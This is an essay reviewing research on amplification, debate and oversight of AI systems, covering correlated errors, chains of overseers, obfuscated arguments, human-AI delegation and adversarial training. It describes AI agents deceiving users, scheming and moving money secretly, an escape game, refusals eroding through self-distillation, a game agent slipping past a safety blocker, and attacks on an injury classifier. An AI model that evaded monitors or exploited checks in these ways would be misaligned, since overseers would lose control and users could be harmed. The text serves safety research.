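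More capable models make fewer errors, but the errors they do make are more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the errors of more accurate models are more correlated. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the same models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. On one set of hard science questions, the chance that two wrong answers from the smaller model matched rose from 65% to 77% when it reasoned. But reasoning also made the models right more often, and reduced the number of problems they usually got wrong by a factor of 2.7. In mathematics, the two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting closed about the same fraction of the remaining gap to a perfect score with or without reasoning. A more capable overseer might make far fewer errors, but another copy of it would be less likely to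 notice the ones that remain.

A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) gives the limit on how far voting can reduce errors. In some situations, each copy is more likely to be wrong than right. As the number of copies grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of such situations, because voting removes nearly all the errors in the others. Estimating this limit from correlations between pairs can make it look lower than it is. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from those correlations. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, but no vote among those models could have solved any of them.

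But shared errors don't always multiply. Suppose there is a 1% chance that training has produced a malign model, and that every copy of a malign model fails. The risk stays at 1% when ten copies are consulted, with or without voting, because they are all malign or all benign. It grows only when another round of training adds a new chance of failure. Ten rounds at 1% each would bring it to about 10%, far less than the near-certain failure in the opening example.

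Errors do the most damage when copies make the same error on a given question but errors on different questions are independent. Voting cannot remove an error the copies share, and each further question brings another chance of one. Even in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, where no move went wrong in both test runs of 10,000 moves, a few moves in the full run had unusually high error rates, and one of them took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the number of shared errors by discarding responses that were too long or badly formatted, since these often came from a confused model, but a malign copy would have no reason to produce such responses.

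Adding other safety techniques raises the same question of whether failures are independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together in 10% of cases, so nine of the safeguards add no protection.

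### Making bad inputs harder to find

Christiano's separate proposal, *security amplification*, aims to make it harder to find attacks, his term for inputs that make every copy fail. He measured security by the effort needed to find a bad input, because an input that nobody could find in practice would do little harm. If each round doubled that effort, thirty rounds would multiply it by about a billion. The method is meant to remove weaknesses that the model inherits from the person it learned from. Developers would have to deal separately with new weaknesses, which training can introduce.

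His main candidate was *meta-execution*, the technique of splitting both a message and the reasoning among copies, so that no copy reads the whole message or does all the reasoning.

Christiano also considered a harder case, in which the agent fails if it even thinks of the fatal phrase "not playing solitaire". The copies don't know that the phrase is dangerous, so they can't deliberately avoid it. But they can vary their behaviour at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to force them to produce any particular unusual phrase. One copy may still come across the phrase by chance in a long computation, but reliability amplification can deal with such isolated accidents. Christiano thought that an agent with a fatal phrase as common as "one more" would be too insecure to start with.

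An *unreasonably compelling argument* is harder to handle, because someone eventually has to judge the argument itself. Suppose an attacker finds a false argument that persuades any planner to disable the trains' manual override. With meta-execution, one copy could ask whether a conclusion follows from two premises without reading all three in full. Another could read a summary of the reasoning and ask whether it should have persuaded anyone.

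The attacker would then need an argument that also survives this review, a review of the review, and so on. If such an argument exists, further rounds of security amplification can't make it harder to find. Christiano struggled to imagine such an argument that was plainly wrong, and was unsure whether one that survived every review should count as an attack. But the reviewers are copies of the person the argument first persuaded, so they may share the weakness it exploits.

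Christiano's experiments with meta-execution in a programming project made him significantly more optimistic about these ideas, but he later concluded that meta-execution can't work on its own.

### The complexity argument

In a later post, Christiano explained more precisely how a group could be safer than its members. Suppose the complexity of a question can be measured, and the simplest attack on one person has complexity 40. If the group can break every question into pieces of complexity 30 or less, no member encounters an attack. An attack on the group must then be more complex than 40. Building a group out of such groups might raise the threshold again.

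His measure starts from a person who picks questions at random using any strategy that isn't actively malicious. Half of the time, the person picks a random question, imagines answering it, and chooses one of the subquestions that come up. If μ(Q) is the probability of ending up with question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

Each extra bit of complexity makes a question half as likely. A subquestion can be simpler than the question it came from because many different questions lead to it. "When did the tunnel last flood?" might come up in planning maintenance, setting insurance premiums or choosing a new route. If each question has N subquestions, and Q₁, Q₂ and so on all lead to Q′, then

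μ(Q′) ≥ (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

Suppose N is 16 and 1,024 questions lead to Q′, each with a complexity of 40 bits. Their combined probability is 2^−30, and dividing by 32 gives 2^−35, so Q′ has a complexity of at most 35 bits. If only one question led to Q′, the formula would guarantee no reduction. A subquestion therefore has to leave out enough detail that nobody could guess the original question from it. With 16 subquestions, that means leaving out about five bits of information.

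Developers could partly test whether simple questions are safe. Christiano estimated that one person could try about 200,000 random questions a year, and ten people could try two million. If they concentrated on suspicious questions, they might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often, which he thought would equal checking 100 million (10^8) random questions. He would be surprised if they found an attack on a careful, well-informed overseer this way. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 questions contain no attack, but not that 10^30 do. On his scale, these correspond to about 27 and 100 bits, so safety depends on how far the group can break questions down.

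Breaking questions down this far makes the group worse at skills such as translation, and after enough rounds nobody in it may know French. Christiano accepted such losses on the condition that enough copies of an overseer who can answer only the billion most common questions could together carry out arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning, but nobody had shown that they could. He also doubted that his definition of complexity was the right one.

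A group of copies may be unsafe even if every question they are asked is safe, as with Yudkowsky's bureaucracy of clerks. In Christiano's example, one copy asks what the user wants, and another asks which action would best satisfy the answer. No single copy has failed, so voting and smaller questions would not be enough. Christiano thought the people breaking down questions would need a better theory of which kinds of optimisation take control away from the user.

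### Chains of overseers

Each new agent also has to pass an inspection by the previous overseer, so the process can fail at any round. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models this as a series of games. A trusted "Guard" tries to control a stronger "Houdini", and if it succeeds, a model at Houdini's level becomes the next Guard. The paper measures skill with Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player rated 400 points higher is expected to win about 10 games out of 11. The probability that the whole series succeeds is the product of the Guards' probabilities of winning each game.

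Splitting one large jump into smaller ones makes each game easier for the Guard but adds games. Suppose the final Houdini is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability, and that skill at both roles rises in step with general ability. The table applies the formula to a game that favours neither side and to one in which the Guard has an 800-point advantage over an equally able Houdini.

| Steps | Even game | Game that favours the Guard |
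|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 88% |

If the two sides of the game are evenly matched, extra steps only add chances to fail. Extra steps help when the Guard has an advantage, which amplification is supposed to give the overseer. Christiano's small steps therefore help only if the amplified overseer is better at finding faults than the new agent is at hiding them.

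Engels and colleagues estimated these advantages by having language models play four games against each other, then calculated how often the best chain would succeed across a gap of 400 points. The success rate was 9.4% in a simulated AI escape, 10.0% when the Guard had to detect a hidden fault in a program, and 13.5% in the party game Mafia. In debate it was 51.7%, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The Guards were not amplified systems, so these figures are not estimates for iterated amplification. Their model also assumes that the links are independent, which would not hold if one overseer passed a flaw to the next.

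Small failure rates also matter if such chains have to succeed repeatedly. If each chain has a 1% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control falls below half after 69 chains.

Experiments with real training chains show that errors need not grow. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a small model labelled strategy-game problems to train a larger one, which then labelled problems for a still larger one. Without a filter, the last model scored 39.1, barely more than the 38.1 it reached when it learned directly from the smallest model. When a filter selected the labels that seemed trustworthy, the last model scored 48.2 with the chain and 44.1 with direct training. Filtering therefore raised the chain's advantage over direct training from 1.0 to 4.1 points. However, the experiment measured skill at games, and no teacher was trying to get bad labels past the filter.

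Repeated training can also change a model's behaviour in ways its individual outputs don't reveal. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, studied a model trained against a reward model while people's feedback on its outputs updated the reward model. The model learned to produce poor outputs that the reward model rated highly, and feedback on those outputs reinforced the reward model's errors. In small experiments, the researchers prevented this by penalising the model for influencing later versions of the reward model.

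*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports a similar drift without a learned reward. In each round, a language model learned to answer a request as it would have with a short cue added. The cue could be as harmless as the word "Excellent". The researchers used 20 harmful requests that the original model had refused or answered safely. Over the rounds, the share of other harmful requests the model complied with, measured on a separate test, rose from 31% to 97%, while its performance in mathematics remained intact.

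The researchers deliberately reported the version that behaved worst. Harmless requests selected to cause the drift raised compliance to as much as 83%, while randomly generated ones did not cause it. No person split up questions, so this was not a test of iterated amplification. But both methods use distillation to teach a model to answer without the extra help its teacher had, and here that step alone weakened the model's refusals. A vote among copies of the latest model would probably have missed the change, because all the copies would have drifted together. Keeping the original model as a judge might have exposed it.

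## Can hard problems be split into parts that people can judge?

Voting and filtering can make a group of copies more reliable, but the group also needs questions it can divide. Christiano and his critics disagree about how many hard problems can be divided. The 2018 experiments did not settle this, because every task in them came with a known rule for splitting it.

### A modest assumption that has to hold many times

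In any one round, amplification only has to improve slightly on a single copy of the model. For example, a planner who can ask ten questions about a draft of a transit system only has to judge it a little better than a planner who can't. This doesn't require a complete method for designing transit systems.

But the gain has to appear in the twentieth round as well as the first, and for every kind of question that comes up. Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe a broader hypothesis called *factored cognition* in *Debate update*. It holds that much of what a model knows can be supported by an argument whose steps a person could each understand, even if the whole argument is far too long to read. The argument may differ from how the model actually reached its answer.

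Critics reply that the hard step often isn't in any of the parts. One engineer recalled projects where the best fix for a laser problem was a different algorithm, and the best fix for a chip problem was to notice that the users needed something else. In this engineer's experience, ten people could design a better device than one, but only because they constantly explained things to each other. The engineer thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed. The city's planner could face the same difficulty. If the cheapest way to relieve a crowded tunnel is to change the fares, an assistant assigned to cut the cost of the tunnel won't find it, and one working on fares has no reason to think about tunnels.

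Another critic pointed to the economy, where companies have strong financial reasons to divide expert work well. Even so, a business owner who knows contract law will usually get a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together. The critic granted that production lines and competitive markets divide some problems very well. But amplification has to split nearly every subproblem too, and a single one that people can't split may spoil the result.

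Defenders of the method reply that copies of one model would have no office politics. They add that developers could work out a good way of collaborating once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. The critic found the second reply more convincing, because coordination is hard even among people who trust each other. During the pandemic, the members of one shared house trusted each other's reports completely but still spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection risk. The negotiations became easy only when they put a price on each unit of risk.

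The process can also fail in a subtler way, even when everyone involved means well. Suppose an assistant deep in the tree ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive enough, each level passes it on. A very large tree would produce many such messages, and the most persuasive ones would reach the top whether or not they were true.

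### Early experiments with people

The research organisation Ought explored the hypothesis with human participants. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists software for splitting questions recursively, experiments in which people evaluated experts' answers piece by piece, and an experiment in relay programming. In the relay, each programmer worked for a few minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle like those on the website Project Euler and left notes in a shared document for the next programmer.

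One participant said that people spent most of their time catching up and often repeated earlier work. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn.

Not everyone sympathetic to amplification was surprised by this. One researcher had predicted that solving a hard puzzle in ten-minute turns would take more than fifty times as long as it takes one person working alone. At that rate, five hours of work would take more than 250 hours, or 1,500 turns. The researcher later said that thirty-minute turns would have looked much more promising.

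The relay is an imperfect test of amplification. Each participant took over the whole problem from the previous one, whereas amplification gives each copy a separate question. The participants also had little chance to develop good habits for working this way. But amplification depends on explanations too, and the relay suggests that explaining unfinished reasoning can take longer than doing the reasoning.

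OpenAI had more success with a task that splits more naturally into parts. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a book and then to summarise the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each step quickly without having read the book. For about 5% of books, the final summary was as good as one written by a person.

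This was progress on a task that would otherwise take a judge many hours, and people trained the model throughout. But the method can lose details that matter only in combination with others. If a remark in chapter two explains the ending, the summary of chapter two may already have dropped it, and a person judging that summary would have no reason to object.

### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

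Barnes and Christiano found a more general difficulty while testing debate, the method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. They used people in all the roles and gave them physics questions. To keep the questions hard, they accepted only judges who passed a reasoning test but got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

Early debates exposed several dishonest tactics, and new rules blocked most of them. One tactic was to make a vague statement and decide later what it meant, so the new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater (or a teammate, if the debater was human) who had not seen the rest of the debate. But no rule stopped *obfuscated arguments*, in which both sides know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the mistake.

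Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, the large number from the code-breaking challenge. Suppose the debate is about whether it has any prime factors other than itself. It does, and the honest debater can prove this with a reliable test that doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater chooses a number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no such factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no such factor above X.

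The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which, because finding it reliably would require being able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can insist that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere too. When the judge examines individual steps, every step of the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

In this example, the honest debater could probably convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof, so Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. To argue for a false conclusion F, the dishonest debater chooses a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, then claims both A and A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"). In logic, A ⇒ F is false only when A is true and F is false.

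Together, these claims prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false too, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater then defends each claim in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, B and C:

| Claim | The claim is false if |
|---|---|
| B ⇒ A | A is false and B is true |
| (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | A is false and B is false |
| C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is true |
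| (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten levels, the argument contains 1,024 claims, of which 1,023 are true. A judge who checks 50 at random has a 4.9% chance of finding the mistake. If all 50 are true, the judge has learned very little, because they would also all be true in an honest argument.

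Barnes and Christiano thought that dishonest debaters could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. Honest arguments were often long and fragile too. In their examples, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable. They had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws.

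Earlier theory suggested that people could use debate to check enormous arguments by examining only a small part of them. That theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with realistic debaters, people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for mistakes or robust enough that a few mistakes wouldn't overturn it. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument behind them. An expert may be justifiably confident because of long experience, which is hard to turn into steps a layperson can check.

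Amplification has an equivalent problem. A decomposition may include questions the model can't answer, and the person combining the answers doesn't know which ones they are. People can't always tell a decomposition that leads to a wrong answer from one that leads to the right answer without working through the entire tree of questions.

### A debate in which nobody has to find the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules of debate so that the honest side can win without finding the mistake. Their protocol works as follows:

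1. A prover, Alice, splits her claim into smaller claims.
2. An estimator, Bob, assigns each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice chooses one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues with that claim, until a person can judge what remains.

Suppose Alice defends the false conclusion F with the claims A and A ⇒ F. Bob doesn't know which claim is false, so he gives each a 50% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know either, so she can't reliably show that either probability is too low. Her argument fails because claims this uncertain don't establish F.

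Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover with a suitable argument can always win, however much computing power the estimator has. They also proved that an honest estimator with about as much computation as a dishonest prover can win on average, even if the prover uses obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano lacked this second result.

The disadvantage is that Bob can also give low probabilities to claims that are true. To win, an honest Alice needs a *stable* argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 100 independent claims are all true. If each claim has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%, but this falls to about 37% if each claim has a probability of 99%. Few people can judge a claim finely enough to tell 99% from 99.9%. The same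 change would hardly affect an argument that needs only 60 of the 100 claims to be true.

The protocol can't distinguish correct unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects all unstable arguments. Instability therefore makes the method less useful but not less safe. It would still be a serious limit if most of the important arguments were unstable, as the honest physics arguments often seemed to be.

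The proof also assumes that whichever answer is right, yes or no, has a proof that can be checked by someone who may consult human judgement. Alice must also be able to find at least one stable argument whose parts she can resolve. Finally, the results describe a game in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can, so training has to produce debaters who play close to this way. A first attempt to train language models with the protocol, on multiple-choice questions about long texts, failed. The researchers blamed a mismatch between the theory's assumptions and how such models learn.

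Even the definition of stability was hard to get right. An earlier preprint defined it using conditional probabilities (the probability of one claim given others), which caused an error in the main theorem. Three additional authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the probability of each claim separately.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a reader's post about the 2025 version, examines another weak point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had described making arguments more stable by taking a majority vote over several pieces of evidence for each claim. This works if the pieces are independent, but the protocol cannot verify this. The post's author had never worked on debate and had not had the analysis checked, but the original paper had already listed the problem as unsolved.

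### When the parts still need judgement

Irving returned to the problem in 2026, this time to explain what existing methods can't do. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan to let AI agents take over more and more of alignment research. Each generation of agents would help show that the next one is safe. The plan has the same structure as Christiano's sequence of agents and overseers, and it also starts from an agent that people have reason to trust.

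The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not *scheming* (pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the work, because some of the necessary tasks have no clear standard of success and people make systematic mistakes when judging them.

Splitting a hard task may still leave parts that are hard to judge. Suppose researchers deliberately train a small model to deceive people, then test a method for detecting the deception. Part of assessing the next agent's safety would be deciding how much this experiment reveals about that agent. Experts may disagree, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment. According to Bowkis and colleagues, however, debate, recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification all assume that one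 person can judge each part clearly and correctly.

They think decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, which is close to Christiano's modest assumption. But they consider it an open question how often this is true of alignment research.

Combining the parts creates another difficulty, even when people judge each part correctly. Suppose ten papers each report a test of the next agent that found no sign of scheming. Before reading them, the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent is scheming. An agent that isn't scheming passes every test, and a scheming agent has a 50% chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.02%.

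Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent passes every test. Under these assumptions, the probability of scheming is about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times higher than before, even though each paper's result is the same.

Barnes and Christiano had dealt with a simpler version of this problem by letting debaters take earlier claims into account. A debater who knew that either A or B was false, but not which, could give A a 50% chance of being true, and then give B no chance if A was true. This works when someone knows how the claims are connected, but Bowkis and colleagues are mainly worried about connections that nobody has noticed. Several papers can depend on each other as a group even if no two are correlated, and the pattern can change suddenly. For example, if the next agent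 learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that ruled this out fails at the same time.

They conclude that existing protocols don't handle correlated uncertainty well enough to evaluate a safety assessment. In iterated amplification, the person can ask the copies how their answers depend on one another. But this is another hard question without a clear standard of success, and the copies would be judging blind spots they share.

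Choosing a few decisive papers would reduce the number of connections, but the outcome would then depend on whoever chooses them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a variation in which an agent condenses a large body of research into a few new results, so that people have less to check. Developers would score the new results by how well a separate agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the original research.

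Their paper makes an argument and reports no experiments. They propose testing it on tasks that only experts can judge, and on finished research projects whose results the AI systems haven't seen.

### Delegating subtasks to people

One direct test suggests that the original question can be lost when a model splits it, a problem neither side had emphasised. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, divide questions into subtasks and answer each one. A person had to answer any subtask where the model's stated confidence in its answer was below 80%. The model then combined all the answers.

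The researchers tried this on 191 questions for which the model had low confidence in its overall answer. They used part of this set for calibration and reported results on the other 122. The participants were paid online workers, not specialists. On average, the model produced about nine subtasks per question and passed 20% of them to people. The table shows four of the question sets:

| Questions | People alone | With delegation | AI alone |
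|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that require a search | 45% | 55% | 30% |
| Long stories | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 0% | 18.2% | 0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50% | 8.3% | 33.3% |

The gain on factual questions is the best evidence for decomposition here. Many of these questions require several facts, such as the year of one event and who took office that year. People looked up the facts the model was unsure about, and people and the model together did better than either could alone.

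The gain on the stories is less impressive than it looks, because the model passed only 0.5% of those subtasks to people and the final accuracy was the same as the AI's. The improvement on Humanity's Last Exam comes from just two correct answers.

In a test of detecting deception, participants had to decide whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. With delegation, every answer was wrong in all three sets of transcripts, although unaided people had answered 57%, 17% and 100% of the same items correctly. Each set had at most ten items, so the percentages are rough, but the decompositions show clearly why delegation failed.

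In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split the task into ten questions on topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none were about what the tutor was trying to do. In another transcript, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered all of them with high confidence, and passed none to a person.

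The failures on some puzzles closely match the critics' complaint. The model translated each statement in a logic puzzle into formal notation but never made a subtask of working out which combination of statements was possible, so whoever combined the answers had to do the hard step. On some science questions, the model answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence and still reached the wrong conclusion, and nothing in the procedure could reveal the mistake.

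Across the 122 questions, individual participants were right about 26% of the time with delegation and 28% without it. A better model might write better subtasks, and Xu and colleagues suggest telling it to keep the task's purpose in mind. But the confidence threshold also poorly identified where people could help. On the deception tasks, the model was as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

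*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tried to correct these faults. In its version of delegation, the model first stated the overall objective and explained how each subtask served it. The model measured its confidence by answering each subtask several times, and people could review the combined answer. The complete study involved 416 raters and 3,957 questions from eight datasets.

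With delegation by Gemini, a vote of three raters was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% without assistance. But the average conceals two opposite effects:

| Questions on which Gemini was | People alone | Effect of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (about 37%) | 36.2% correct | Accuracy fell to 21.8% |
| Right (about 63%) | More accurate than on the rest | Accuracy rose by 11.5 points |

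With assistance, people followed the model more closely, which helped when it was right. But they corrected only about a fifth of its errors, compared with more than a third without assistance. In one dataset, where raters judged whether a robot's plan was safe, their accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 84.9%. On questions about different cultures, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so most raters mainly reviewed its answers.

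Shi and colleagues did not assign raters to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result. If the result holds, it is a problem for amplification. The assisted raters did about one percentage point better than Gemini alone, which was right on about 63.4% of the questions, so the study arguably meets the modest assumption. But a new model trained on their answers would learn most of Gemini's mistakes, which would now appear to have a human judge's approval. If people deferred to the model again in the next round, they would have even less chance to correct those mistakes.

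The study also found that unaided raters were right and Gemini was wrong on 13.2% of all the questions, so people still have something to add. Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence without the model's verdict, or asking for their judgement before they see any advice. Either change would make the human answer more independent without changing how the question is split.

### Where a proof checker can judge the parts

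In mathematics, people can divide work without trusting whoever does each part. Mathematicians can split a long proof into lemmas, or intermediate results, and a team of people or AI agents can then write each lemma's proof in a form that a computer can check.

When a team of agents completes a long proof this way, many short contributions produce a result that few people could follow from beginning to end. This is relevant to Yudkowsky's doubt that difficult thinking can be divided. But if mathematicians have already found the main ideas and chosen the lemmas, the agents only have to fill in and connect the parts. Their success is then weaker evidence that agents can find a good way to divide a problem nobody has solved.

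The agents also have a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed rules. Once the checker accepts a lemma, other agents can use it without reading the proof or trusting whoever wrote it. Even if all the agents share a mistaken belief, they can't get a false lemma past a sound checker. The checker also verifies how the lemmas fit together, so nobody has to estimate how the lemmas' uncertainties are correlated.

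An obfuscated argument would fail for the same reason. One of the claims A and A ⇒ F is false, and the dishonest debater could not prove it. People still have to confirm that a theorem's formal statement means what they think it means, but this is usually much less work than checking a long proof themselves.

A program could help with some of the transit planner's work in the same way, for example by proving that the signalling rules never allow two trains onto the same section of track. But no program can prove how much disruption a neighbourhood should accept for a better service later, or whether a polite AI tutor is trying to deceive its user. Amplification is meant for questions like these, where the only check on the combined answer is the judgement of the person and the copies that produced it.

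## Can training find and remove rare catastrophic behaviour?

Training can only correct the bad decisions that somebody finds. In Christiano's catastrophe model, a tester looks for a situation where the system fails, training penalises the failure, and the tester searches again. Since 2017 researchers have tried versions of this loop on game-playing agents, simulated robots and language models. They have found many failures but have rarely been able to show that none were left.

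### Blocking dangerous moves in video games

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues wanted an agent to learn a game without making a single catastrophic move, even at the start of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't do this, because the agent learns that a move is bad only by trying it. So a person watched every frame for about four and a half hours and replaced each dangerous move with a safe one. A second network, the blocker, learned to imitate the person's decisions and then took over from them.

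The researchers defined a "catastrophe" for each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The blocker prevented all of them in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, it reduced deaths from about 5,000 to about 100 per million frames.

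Road Runner was harder partly because an agent that died at the right moment repeated the first level, where it could score more points than on the second. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It went to the top right corner of the screen and waited for the coyote to kill it. The blocker presumably missed this because the position looked unlike the others, and the death rate rose almost to its level without any oversight. The agent found this method through random exploration, not by planning to fool the blocker, and the reward reinforced whatever the blocker let through. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the blocker's training data, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

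For comparison, Saunders and colleagues also penalised catastrophic moves without blocking them, which is closer to Christiano's procedure. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain in a game, but the agents never stopped making catastrophic moves. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot what it had learned. Once it avoided the forbidden zone, it no longer saw the penalty, and further training gradually undid the learning until it made the mistake again. Long after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move still varied between one in a billion and 30%. It stopped attempting these moves completely only when the researchers froze the network and made it always pick its most probable move.

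Christiano argues that the search eventually ends, but he assumes that the learner makes a limited number of mistakes, and this agent had no such limit. His procedure would probably catch each relapse, because it repeats the search before every episode, but the developers would have to keep running the search.

The human labour was also hard to scale. The time a person needs is

seconds per decision × decisions seen per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

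For Pong, collecting 120 examples of catastrophic moves took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. But once an agent has learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempts a catastrophic move only about once in 100,000 decisions, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. The blocker therefore takes longer to train when the agent behaves better, unless someone has a way to seek out catastrophes.

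### Learning from an agent's earlier failures

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, developed a way to find rare catastrophic failures. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to stand up without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who starts the robot from random positions would need about 330,000 episodes, more than were used in training, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

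The robot had fallen far more often earlier in training. The researchers used those early falls to train a network that predicts how likely the robot is to fall from a given starting position. Their tester draws many positions at random, picks the one with the highest predicted risk, and runs the robot from there. If the robot stays up, the tester draws a new set.

| Task | Episodes to find a failure at random | Episodes with the predictor | Typical speed-up |
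|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid robot | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

Each figure is the median over five agents.

The same predictor helps estimate how often failures happen. Suppose 1% of starting positions are risky, the robot falls from one in 1,000 of those, and it never falls from the rest. Its true failure rate is one in 100,000. A tester who uses only risky positions sees a fall about every 1,000 episodes and can multiply that rate by 1% to get the true one. In practice the tester can't be sure that the other positions are safe, so Uesato and colleagues selected riskier positions more often and then weighted each result to correct for this. A poor predictor makes the estimate slower to settle but doesn't bias it, as long as every position that could cause a fall can still be selected.

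The method assumes that earlier versions of the agent fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. That is plausible for failures of balance and steering but much less so for a malign system, because a planner that takes control once it can succeed may never have tried when it was weaker. The early training data would then contain nothing that would help predict the takeover.

### A filter for injuries

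In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known test on language models, which Christiano had originally proposed. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. If the new sentence introduced a physical injury, it counted as a catastrophe. A smaller model, the classifier, scored each sentence, and the system kept generating until the classifier accepted one. No program can decide what counts as an injury in a story, so people had to judge every example, as they would with most real catastrophes.

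The team first trained the classifier on ordinary snippets from the stories. It then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it each time:

1. Contractors wrote about 1,500 examples by hand, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would accept.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these examples, which produced about 12,500 more.
3. Contractors wrote about 4,900 examples with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

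*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* compares the classifier before and after these rounds:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of comparisons won against unfiltered text | 49.3% | 49.4% |

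A share of 50% in the last row would mean that filtering did not reduce quality. The system could use a very cautious classifier, which rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, because the language model could write a replacement. The team attributed much of the reliability to this caution, which was already present before any adversarial training. Such caution may not be possible elsewhere, since a train dispatcher, for example, can't reject a quarter of all safe signals and wait for better ones.

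Adversarial training doubled the effort needed to break the classifier, but someone with the right tool could still do it in less than half an hour. Redwood Research wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project had fallen well short of its goal, a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and that its first announcement had been too positive. The team still found failures by random sampling, and adversarial training had not made these rarer. One researcher spent about 40 minutes constructing a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% chance of describing an injury.

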